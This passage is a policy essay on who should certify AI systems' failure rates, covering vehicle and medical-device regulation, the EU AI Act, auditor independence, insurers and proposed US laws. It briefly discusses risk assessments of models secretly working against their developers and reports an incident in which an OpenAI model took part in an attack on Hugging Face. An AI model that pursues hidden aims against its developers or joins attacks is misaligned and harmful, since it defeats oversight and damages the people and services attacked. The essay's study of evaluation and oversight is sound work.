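The overall standard is a competent and careful human driver. Under UNECE's *ADS guidance and interpretation document*, a proposed amendment to the guidance, each maker would explain how it defines such a driver, and no approach would be presumed better than another. One maker could compare its vehicles' crash rates with those of selected human drivers, while a competitor could compare behaviour in particular situations. Any numerical limit would be in the maker's safety case, and the approving authority would have to decide whether it was strict enough. The guidance itself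 won't be up for adoption until March 2027, according to UNECE's *Proposal for Guidance and Interpretation document on Global Technical Regulation* (2026).

A lot therefore depends on the competence of the authority that grants approval. When Switzerland asked whether the regulation's competence requirements also covered authorities that accept another country's approval, Britain's representative replied that they covered only the authority that grants it. This makes sense, because recognition would be pointless if every country repeated the work. But a mistake by one authority can put the same faulty car on the roads of many countries. Britain will keep a second check, because its Automated Vehicles Act requires a separate British authorisation as well as type approval.

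The rules also treat failures differently from a statistical test. SAE's *ADS* (2026), a proposal from an association of engineers, would clarify that if a car collides with something during the tests before approval, the maker must find the root cause and, if the car contributed to the collision, show that it has fixed the problem. In a statistical test that counts failures against a limit, the repaired car would be a new version and the count would have to start again.

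Aviation became safe by using every crash to find and fix causes. This method works less well when nobody can find the cause. Japan has raised this problem about cars that use one AI model for the whole task, from camera image to steering, because investigators can't easily reproduce such a model's mistakes or trace their origin. It proposes discussing whether these cars need their own rules.

Monitoring may be the most useful part of the UN rules for rare failures, because it continues after the fleet has grown. The European Commission has proposed monitoring near misses as well as crashes. Like minor crashes, near misses could give early warning of a bad update. In data on human drivers with 1,402 crashes and 5,262 near-crashes, comparing the distance to the vehicle ahead in one crash and one stretch of normal driving would correctly identify the crash about 88% of the time. However, this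 measure could miss some failures, since a car that drives into a construction site might keep a safe distance from the vehicle ahead throughout.

### Medical devices

Of these regulators, the FDA comes closest to certifying a failure rate for AI, because it often reviews a trial that counts errors, though the rates are not very low.

In 2018 the US Food and Drug Administration authorised IDx-DR, a program that examines photographs of the eye for damage caused by diabetes and gives a result without a doctor. In the trial behind that decision (Abràmoff and colleagues, 2018), the makers set targets beforehand and tested the program on patients in ordinary clinics. Of the 819 patients with complete results, 198 had the disease. The program missed 25 of them, or 13%, with an upper confidence bound of about 17%. It also wrongly flagged 65 of the 621 patients without the disease.

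This was a good trial by the standards of the field, and the program may well help people who would otherwise not have had an eye examination. But even if it had missed nobody, a trial with 198 diseased patients could only have supported a claim that its miss rate was below 1.5%. To show that it missed fewer than one diseased patient in 1,000, the makers would have needed about 12,400 participants and no misses.

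Most AI devices reach the American market with less evidence than this. Their makers usually have to show only that the device is "substantially equivalent" to one already on sale. *How medical AI devices are evaluated* (2021), by Eric Wu, James Zou and colleagues, examined the public summaries of 130 AI devices that the FDA had allowed onto the market. For 59 devices, the summary didn't give the number of test cases. The median for the other 71 was 300 cases, which would support an upper limit of 1% on the error rate if the device made no errors. If only half of those patients had the disease, the upper limit on the share of diseased patients it missed would be 2%. Of the 130 devices, 126 had been tested only on old records.

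Small samples are reasonable when a doctor checks every result and errors are common enough to measure. They can't reveal that a program fails on one patient in 10,000, so the FDA has to rely on hospital reports to find such rare failures, and it can order a recall when the reports show a problem. The FDA also lets makers agree on a plan for future updates in advance. Makers then don't have to file a new application for each version, but the original sample becomes even weaker evidence about the program in use.

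In Europe, makers of the simplest medical devices certify their own products. All other devices, including most diagnostic software, need a certificate from a *notified body*, an organisation (often a private company) that a national government has authorised to assess products. The maker chooses and pays the notified body, which reviews the maker's documents, clinical evidence and quality system, and can suspend or withdraw the certificate.

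The weakness of this arrangement became obvious when the French company PIP was caught filling breast implants with cheap industrial silicone. Its notified body, TÜV Rheinland, had approved the quality system, and the company hid the silicone during inspections. In 2017 the EU's Court of Justice ruled that the law at the time did not generally oblige a notified body to make surprise visits, test the implants or read the company's business records. The EU has since required surprise visits at least once every five years. These help against fraud, but they won't reveal a software fault that the maker doesn't know about.

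### High-risk systems under the EU's AI Act

The AI Act borrows this European model but uses outside certifiers much less. Article 43 of the Act decides who assesses what:

| High-risk use | Who assesses the system | Duties apply from |
|---|---|---|
| Critical infrastructure, education, hiring, credit and public benefits, policing, migration, courts and elections | The provider itself | 2 December 2027 |
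| Biometrics, such as face recognition | The provider if it fully applies official standards, otherwise a notified body | 2 December 2027 |
| Safety parts of products with their own EU rules, such as lifts and toys | Whoever assesses the product under those rules | 2 August 2028 |

A company that sells a hiring system declares that its own system meets the rules, and nobody outside the company has to read the test report before sales begin. Authorities can later demand the documents and order the system off the market, but a rejected applicant is unlikely to give them a reason to investigate.

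Providers of biometric systems must go to a notified body until there are official standards, or substitute rules from the Commission, for them to apply. Finishing the standards will therefore reduce outside checking. The Commission originally asked the European standards organisations to deliver them by April 2025. The first draft to reach public consultation, in October of that year, was about quality management. A standard of that kind sets out how a company should organise its testing, but not how many failures are too many.

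A notified body that does assess an AI system will be able to look at the training and test data, demand further tests or run its own, and, as a last resort, examine the model itself. Germany's TÜV companies, which also inspect cars and lifts, are preparing for this work. *KI macht Fehler. Wie der TÜV sie daran hindern will* (Jürgens, 2026) describes the laboratory where they are trying to work out how to recognise a trustworthy AI system. They know how to test a solar panel by dropping hailstones on it, but the Act doesn't specify an equivalent test for a face-recognition system.

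### Leading AI models

The developers of the most capable models publish their own assessments of whether a model could cause a catastrophe. These assessments concern events that have never happened, such as a model secretly working against its developer, so there are no failures to count.

Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026) argues much as a safety case does. It makes eight main claims about the risk of *misalignment*, meaning that a model pursues aims its developer didn't intend, and supports each with evidence. It states its conclusions in words rather than numbers. For example, it calls severe, unnoticed misalignment that affects a model's behaviour everywhere "very unlikely", and the expected harm from known misalignment "low". The report also lists ways in which it might be wrong and includes Claude's review of the assessment, though Claude is the model family being assessed.

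Describing the risk in words is arguably more honest than inventing a figure of one in a million. But a reader can't tell whether "very unlikely" means one chance in 20 or one in 10,000, and two experts could both use the phrase and still disagree about whether to release the model.

METR, a non-profit organisation that evaluates AI models, has checked several of Anthropic's claims. The terms changed a lot within a few weeks:

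| Published in 2026 | Subject | What METR had | Anthropic's rights over the text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 22 September | Whether Claude Opus 5.5 greatly speeds up AI research | Ten working days of access to test the model, among other evidence | To review and edit it |
| 20 October | Risk from misalignment | Anthropic's internal risk report only | To veto it or remove passages; it did neither |
| 5 November | Risk from automated AI research | A private version of the risk report and extensive internal data | To remove non-public information |

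The September work was unpaid, which avoids one conflict of interest, but METR (2026) says the work wasn't meant to verify whether Anthropic had complied with its own thresholds.

In the October review, *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*, Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) agreed that the risk was low, but mainly because the models weren't capable enough to do catastrophic damage. They called the report "far from adequate for confidently ruling out misalignment". Limited capability becomes a weaker reason for confidence with every new model, so a certificate based on it ought to expire quickly.

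METR saw far more for the November review than it had before. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR again agreed that the risk of catastrophe from the models that existed on 15 July was low. But it disagreed with Anthropic about whether those models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold, which METR thought was plausible.

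The public can't check most of the reasoning. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on the same day, Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence that METR had found most informative. Anthropic's reason was that the information could help other developers move faster, which is a fair concern if faster progress is itself the danger. METR could at least disclose the cuts and describe the kind of evidence that was missing. METR had seen a lot by November, compared with little for its October review, but readers could see everything it wrote in that review and now have to trust its judgement.

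METR's access to Anthropic has become more like an inspector's. Akinai (2026) reports in a Japanese newspaper that since 15 October, six METR staff have been able to use Anthropic's internal tools and systems almost as freely as the company's own risk team, and that Anthropic can't veto publication of their risk analysis. But METR can't stop a release. Anthropic also invited METR in and could presumably end the arrangement, which Boeing can't do with the FAA.

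The US government can, in practice, stop the release of an AI model. In June 2026 an executive order called for a voluntary framework under which developers give the government access to their most capable models up to 30 days before release. The order states that it creates no licensing requirement. But that month the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models, which became available again on 1 July. OpenAI limited the initial release of another model at the government's request. An October 2026 analysis in Lawfare, a publication on law and security, calls the result a de facto licensing system.

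This framework offers early access, backed by a real power to refuse. Thirty days would also be long enough to count failures properly. At 1,000 short questions a second, a government tester could finish the 3 million runs needed to set a limit of one in a million on the failure rate within an hour, and could run 2.6 billion by the end of the month. It is hard to find out whether anyone does this, because the administration was refusing to release information about the framework in early November, according to The Information.

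## Who should certify the failure rates of AI systems?

Certifying a failure rate involves several jobs, and a body that is good at one may be bad at another. In the pharmacy example, somebody has to write the test, which means defining a failure, sampling the prescriptions and setting how many failures the system may have. Somebody then runs the test, and somebody else should check that they ran it honestly. Once the system is in use, somebody has to monitor its performance, and somebody needs the power to withdraw the certificate.

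A body that does all of this has to judge its own work. A private certifier that wrote too easy a test would have to admit the mistake, and probably lose a client, before it could withdraw the certificate. Splitting the jobs avoids this. There are four main candidates:

| Candidate | Independence | Skill | Access to the model | Capacity | Accountability |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| The developer | None, since it profits from a pass | The best | Complete | Ample | To courts and regulators, mostly after harm |
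| A licensed private certifier | Depends on who chooses and pays it | Good, but experts are scarce | By contract or by law | Grows with demand | Can lose its licence |
| A government laboratory | From developers, but not from politicians | Hard to recruit on public salaries | By law | Limited by its budget | To ministers and the legislature |
| An insurer | Loses money if it underrates a risk it covers | Strong in statistics, weaker on AI | By contract | Limited so far | To its shareholders |

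### When companies choose and pay their auditors

In most arrangements, the maker chooses and pays whoever assesses its product. The best evidence on how this affects assessors comes from Gujarat, India, where heavily polluting factories must hire private auditors to measure their emissions. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment with 473 of these factories. About half, selected at random, continued to choose and pay their own auditors. For the rest, the researchers assigned auditors at random and paid them a fixed fee from a common fund, enough to cover proper measurements and a modest profit. Independent staff repeated some readings, and in the second year the auditors' pay also depended on their accuracy.

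Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of factories exceeded the limit for particles in the air, when 59% actually did. Auditors under the new system were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories responded by polluting less. Because the researchers introduced random assignment, the fee and the repeated readings together, the experiment doesn't show how much each contributed to the improvement.

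Competition can make the problem worse. *Customer-Driven Misconduct* (Bennett, Pierce and colleagues, 2013) examined about 28 million vehicle emissions tests in New York State and found that private garages were more lenient where they had more competitors. A driver whose car fails can take it to another garage next time.

An assessor can miss serious problems if its checks aren't thorough, as happened with PIP's breast implants. The assessor, TÜV Rheinland, visited the factory eight times between 1998 and 2008 and announced every visit in advance. In that time it never inspected the company's business records or had the implants tested. French government inspectors discovered in 2010 that the implants contained cheap silicone, after surgeons had reported an unusual number of ruptures. By then, hundreds of thousands of women had received the implants.

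### Would Gujarat's remedy work for AI?

Repeating a measurement is easier for an AI system than for a chimney, because the tester can save every answer. Suppose the pharmacy's system makes 10 dangerous approvals in its 630,000 test cases, but a certifier that wants more business reports only 2, the most that a pass allows. If a public body regrades a random fifth of the saved answers, it has an 83% chance of finding at least one of the eight hidden failures. Regrading all the answers for one certificate in five would take the same amount of work, but would have only a 20% chance of catching this certifier.

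If the system failed three times and the certifier hid one, the chance is 20% either way. That lie does less harm, because a system with three failures is probably not much worse than one with two. The public body also needs its own grader, since the certifier's grader would miss the same failures again.

A regulator can check certifiers by sending them a doctored system under an invented company's name, a check that has no equivalent in Gujarat. If the system fails on one prescription in 10,000, ten times the limit, the test should produce about 63 failures, so chance couldn't explain a report of only two.

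Random assignment is harder to copy. Gujarat had hundreds of factories with similar chimneys. The market for hiring systems or medical chatbots may come to look similar, with many products and many firms able to test them. But only a handful of companies build the most capable models, and few outside organisations can evaluate them. With, say, three evaluators and five developers, random assignment would mostly mean each evaluator repeatedly learning a new company's systems from scratch.

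The false reports in Gujarat also concerned a simple measurement. A certifier of AI systems can make more choices that are hard to call lies, such as using a lenient grader or an operational profile with few difficult cases. Changing how the certifier is paid helps only if someone else has already set the grader and the profile, along with any similar choices.

### Regulatory markets

The best-known argument for private certifiers comes from Gillian Hadfield, a legal scholar, and Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic. In *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (2020), they propose that governments set the outcomes that regulation must achieve and require AI companies to buy regulatory services from competing private regulators. The main difference from self-regulation is that the companies don't set their own goals. For the pharmacy, a government would set the limit of one dangerous approval in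 100,000, and private regulators would compete to find the cheapest reliable way to enforce it.

Hadfield and Clark think governments alone can't keep up with AI, and that a market would attract the money and people needed. Hadfield's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* calls current spending on oversight "a rounding error" compared with the tens of billions that go into building AI. But *Regulatory Markets* (2023), a later version of the proposal, concedes that such markets won't work in all circumstances.

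No country has adopted the whole idea, but American lawmakers have taken up parts of it under the name *independent verification organisations*, meaning private bodies that a government approves to assess AI systems:

| | California's SB 813 | Illinois's SB 315 | The federal FRONTIER Act |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who must hire an outside body | Nobody | Large developers of leading models, every year | Large developers, every year; the very largest also need a licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |
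| What the outside body judges | The risks of an AI system | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework | Whether the developer follows its own safety framework and, for the very largest, whether its protection against catastrophes is adequate |
| Who chooses and pays it | The company | The company | The company |
| Status | Law since September 2026, with rules due by January 2028 | Law since July 2026, with audits from January 2028 | A bill, still in committee in September 2026 |

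California's law is weaker than its early drafts. The law firm Pillsbury thought the 2025 version might let certified developers use their certificates as a defence in court. A later version would have created a state commission to set safety standards, according to a California State Assembly analysis. The final text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), includes neither provision. It requires a state agency to write criteria for approving verifiers and procedures for suspending them. A verifier may charge the company it assesses the market rate, as long as the fee doesn't depend on the result. CIO Dive reports that the governor also signed a companion bill, AB 1405, which creates a state registry of AI auditors and sets standards for their independence.

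The ban on payment by results is sensible, but it leaves verifiers under the pressure that Gujarat's auditors faced, because a company can still hire a different verifier the next year. California could reduce this pressure by assigning verifiers itself, but companies might then stop using the scheme, since it is voluntary.

Illinois requires audits, and *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law* (Levi, Ridgway and colleagues, 2026) describes this as a significant step beyond the laws in California and New York. According to *Show Your Work* (NYU Stern Center for Business and Human Rights, 2026), New York's legislature had passed a similar requirement, but it was dropped during months of negotiation that industry heavily influenced. The Illinois auditor checks whether a developer follows the safety framework it wrote for itself. PIP's certifier similarly approved a documented system rather than the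 product. A developer that promises little can easily pass such an audit, and even a perfect audit would not measure the system's failure rate.

### What the FRONTIER Act would add

The federal bill, the U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026), is closest to Hadfield and Clark's idea. It would require all large developers to have yearly audits like those in Illinois. The very largest would also have to hire a verifier licensed by the Commerce Department and give it unredacted records and access to staff and systems. The verifier would send each report to the government and the developer at the same time. At Boeing, by contrast, some concerns that employees raised on the FAA's behalf never reached the FAA. The government could also order another assessment to reproduce a verifier's findings, much like the repeated readings in Gujarat, though the bill doesn't require it to do so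 regularly.

The bill sets no failure rate. It accepts a developer's precautions if the model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. A catastrophe is a single incident that causes more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion of damage. Two honest verifiers could disagree widely about both the benefits and the risk, and the developer could hire the more optimistic one. The bill also leaves out most of the failures that a failure rate describes well. For example, its definition of a catastrophe would not cover a pharmacy system that kills one patient a week in separate incidents.

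Supporters expect verifiers to compete on their reputations. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, argues that each verifier would have a track record. Fathom, which the California Senate Rules Committee's *SB 813* (2026) analysis lists as the source of California's bill, wants verifiers to be "accountable for real-world outcomes". This can work for the pharmacy, where a wrongly certified system would make too many dangerous approvals within days, but it works badly for catastrophes. Suppose a careful verifier approves models that each have a 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe in a year, and a careless one approves models with a 1% chance. If each oversees five models for ten years, the careful verifier has a 95% chance of seeing no catastrophes, and the careless one has a 60% chance. Testing the verifiers on doctored systems would reveal the difference much sooner.

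Americans for Responsible Innovation's *FRONTIER Act Improves on Prior Proposal, but Requires Critical Changes* objects that the bill would override state safeguards and give whistleblowers no way to report violations. The second flaw is especially serious in a system of paid certifiers, because an employee may be the only person who knows what a company hides during inspections. LegiScan's *FRONTIER Act* page lists sponsors from both parties. The bill will lapse unless the current Congress passes it before the new one meets in January 2027, though its sponsors could reintroduce it.

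### Building an auditing profession

A market of certifiers also needs people who know how to audit AI and a shared idea of what an audit includes. Former OpenAI researcher Miles Brundage launched the non-profit AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI) in January 2026 to develop standards and promote audits rather than to sell them. AVERI proposes four *AI assurance levels*. The lowest involves brief outside tests with limited access, and the highest involves checks thorough enough for rival countries to rely on. These levels would help a buyer distinguish a week's testing from a full investigation, but they don't measure how often the system fails.

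Britain wants a similar profession, partly for economic reasons. The Department for Science, Innovation and Technology's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025) counted more than 524 British companies in AI assurance, which contributed about £1 billion to the economy in 2024. It estimated that their contribution could exceed £18.8 billion by 2035 if the barriers to adopting AI came down. Independent third-party firms made up a relatively small part of the market. The government planned an £11 million innovation fund and a group of experts to draft a code of ethics and work towards professional certification for auditors. The government thought it was too early to certify the auditing methods themselves, because the standards were immature.

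The roadmap supports an AI auditing industry but doesn't require anyone to hire an auditor. The Starmer government, which published it, left office in 2026, and Britain still has no general requirement for outside audits of AI. A professional qualification would help buyers avoid incompetent auditors but would do less to prevent leniency, since Gujarat's auditors were lenient despite being licensed professionals.

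A proposal from the Federation of American Scientists, a policy organisation, is closer to Gujarat's remedy. *We Need An Independent AI Evaluation Clearinghouse* (2026) proposes a body to accredit and fund evaluators, because AI companies currently either test their own systems or choose the firms that do. If every developer paid into the clearinghouse, an evaluator could fail a company without losing income.

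Someone would still have to audit the AI auditors, a concern Desai (2026) raises in *Schellman CEO*. Her company sells accredited AI assessments, so it would gain from a rule requiring accreditation, but her concern is fair. Rechecking auditors' work and testing them on doctored systems would address it better than another layer of documents.

### The developer

Developers know their systems best, and they must test them anyway, since nobody else can repair a fault before release. But they also gain the most if their systems pass. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, Karpf (2026) argues against letting the industry regulate itself. He points out that when Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed rules for everyone, the company was winning the commercial race and preparing to sell shares to the public.

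Amodei doesn't ask for self-certification, however. In June 2026 he called for mandatory tests of risks such as cyberattacks and biological weapons, as Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026) reports. Anthropic's accompanying framework would have given the government legal power to block or delay a release, according to Quartz (2026). In November, Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, outlined a law with five elements:

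- mandatory risk assessments
- outside testing and auditing
- evaluators who work inside the companies
- speed limits to prevent AI from improving itself without human involvement
- control over the general pace of development

The embedded evaluators would have nearly the same access as employees, so they could learn of failures that the developer noticed but never mentioned, which a visitor who runs sealed cases can't see. But evaluators who share an office with the developer's staff for years may start to think like them. Fixed terms would help, and so would a rule that evaluators can't join the company soon afterwards.

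The proposal is still an outline, although Anthropic has voluntarily begun working with embedded evaluators. Terry (2026), in *Dario Amodei Again Urges Congress to Regulate AI*, describes the proposal's reception outside Anthropic as chilly. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, expects the prospects for regulation to change when Democrats take control of Congress in January, but the White House may still resist.

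Developers' own drafts show why they shouldn't write the final rules. In October a bill that Anthropic had been circulating leaked to the press. Hashim's *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach* (2026) called it much weaker than the FRONTIER Act and argued that it might make it legally harder than it is now to prevent a dangerous release. Anthropic then said it would revise the draft, according to Stanciuc's *Anthropic to revise its leaked AI safety bill after a safety backlash* (2026). The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) found that OpenAI's proposal from earlier in the year described the override of state laws in far more detail than the measurement methods and assessors that everything else depended on.

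A developer should therefore search for failures, explain how its system works, and hand over its usage records. It can also suggest dangerous cases for the test, but it shouldn't choose the sealed cases or the grader, or decide whether the system passes.

### A government laboratory

A public laboratory doesn't need to please its clients, and the law can give it access that a private firm would have to negotiate. Critics reply that governments are slow, can't match the industry's salaries, and may let politics decide the result.

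Slowness is less of a problem in counting failures than in most regulation, because computers can finish millions of short test runs in an hour. Staffing is a bigger problem, though the workload depends on whether the laboratory reviews every product itself or only rechecks the work of private certifiers. In the pharmacy example, pharmacists spent 53 hours reviewing the answers that the grader had flagged. Doing the same review for 1,000 products of that size a year would take about 30 full-time staff, while rechecking a fifth of each private certifier's cases would take only about six. The laboratory would still need specialists in every field, from pharmacy to hiring, which is a good reason to leave most routine testing to private firms.

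A government that trains good evaluators will also lose some of them to the companies they evaluate. *Trust but Verify* (2026), a report on California's AI law from the Carnegie Endowment, a research institute, urges the state to strengthen its evaluators. Since working on the report, one of its 13 writers has joined Anthropic and one of its five advisers has joined OpenAI, though another writer has gone to work for the state of California.

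Even a capable evaluator depends on the company it examines if it can't pay for its own computing. METR investigated an incident in which an OpenAI model took part in an attack on Hugging Face, a website that hosts AI models. According to the California State Senate's *California is deciding who may verify AI*, the investigation used about $400,000 of computing credits, which OpenAI provided free. METR also had to rely on a model from the same family as the one involved in the attack. For a government, $400,000 is a small sum, and it would pay for about 13,000 long agent tasks at $30 each.

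The strongest objection to government certification is political. In 2025 the Trump administration renamed the US AI Safety Institute the Center for AI Standards and Innovation and changed its priorities, although the models it was testing had become no safer. A government could also be lenient with a company it favours, or with a system it wants for its own police. Publishing the rule for what counts as a failure and the permitted number of failures before the test makes this harder, because a minister who wants a different result has to change the rule in public. For systems the government uses, a private certifier or another country's laboratory would be more independent.

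Whoever does the testing, only a public authority should be able to force a system off the market. Under the FRONTIER Act, a verifier that finds an imminent catastrophic risk would have to report it to the commerce secretary within 72 hours, and the secretary could suspend the model. An authority for ordinary uses would also need the power to remove systems that exceed their permitted failure rate. The pharmacy's system would exceed its limit at the tenth dangerous approval.

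### Insurers

Insurers have a reason to measure failure rates accurately, because they lose money if they set the premium too low and lose customers if they set it too high. The Hartford Steam Boiler Inspection and Insurance Company began insuring American boilers in 1866 and inspected those it covered. *AI Governance through Markets* (2025) recommends similar market mechanisms, which reduce risk by measuring and pricing it. The Artificial Intelligence Underwriting Company, an American start-up, already combines a standard for AI agents with audits and insurance.

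But an insurer cares only about losses it must pay for. Suppose an AI system has a one-in-1,000 chance each year of causing $10 billion of harm, and the policy pays at most $100 million. The risk costs society $10 million a year on average but costs the insurer only $100,000. The insurer would refuse to spend $1 million a year on tests that removed the risk entirely. PIP's insurer, Allianz, covered only harm that occurred in France, so it had no financial reason to worry about patients in Germany.

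Lawmakers can narrow this gap by requiring developers to carry more insurance, but no insurer could pay the full amount for the largest disasters. Insurers are therefore better suited to monitoring systems that cause many small losses. They see claims from many companies and can raise a premium when a new version starts to fail more often. Swiss Re's claims data, for example, helped check Waymo's safety record. A regulator could require insurers to share such data, since an insurer that notices a problem may otherwise just raise its price or drop the customer.

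### Should certifiers pay for wrong certificates?

If certifiers had to compensate the victims of systems they approved, they would have a strong reason to be careful. But a patient can be harmed even when the certificate is correct, because the pharmacy's limit allows one dangerous approval a day. Some certificates will also be wrong through bad luck, because a system exactly at the limit has a 5% chance of passing an honest test. Certifiers that had to pay in all these cases would either charge very high fees or refuse to test the riskiest systems, which most need testing.

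A better rule would make a certifier liable only for breaking the test procedure, for example by discarding failures or leaving out an earlier attempt. In PIP's case, Germany's highest civil court rejected a patient's claim against TÜV Rheinland in 2017, while a Paris appeal court found the company negligent in 2021. The law then in force didn't specify what a careful certifier had to do. A published test procedure would make negligence much easier to recognise.

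The FRONTIER Act would make licensed verifiers immune from lawsuits over catastrophes caused by models they had assessed, unless a victim could show that the verifier's wilful misconduct had caused a death or serious injury. The argument for immunity is that a firm with $20 million in assets can't pay for $1 billion of damage anyway, and might not find an insurer willing to cover it. The bill relies instead on the threat of losing the licence. A verifier would lose it if a model it had verified lacked adequate protection, unless it had identified the problem and recommended an adequate remedy that the developer ignored. This could encourage verifiers to protect themselves by listing every conceivable weakness, making the serious ones hard to find among the trivial ones.

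A certificate shouldn't protect the developer from lawsuits. If it did, developers would have more reason to choose a lenient certifier, because passing would also give them legal protection. Under California's final law, an audit is relevant evidence in court but doesn't decide the case.

A fine for false reports would avoid most of these problems, because it depends on what the certifier did rather than on how much harm followed. Suppose a certifier expects $1 million of extra business from hiding eight failures. If a public body regrades a fifth of the cases behind every certificate, it has an 83% chance of catching the certifier, so any fine above about $1.2 million makes the lie unprofitable on average. If it fully rechecks only one certificate in five, the fine has to exceed $5 million. Certifiers could deposit the money in advance, so that a small firm couldn't escape the fine by going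 bankrupt.
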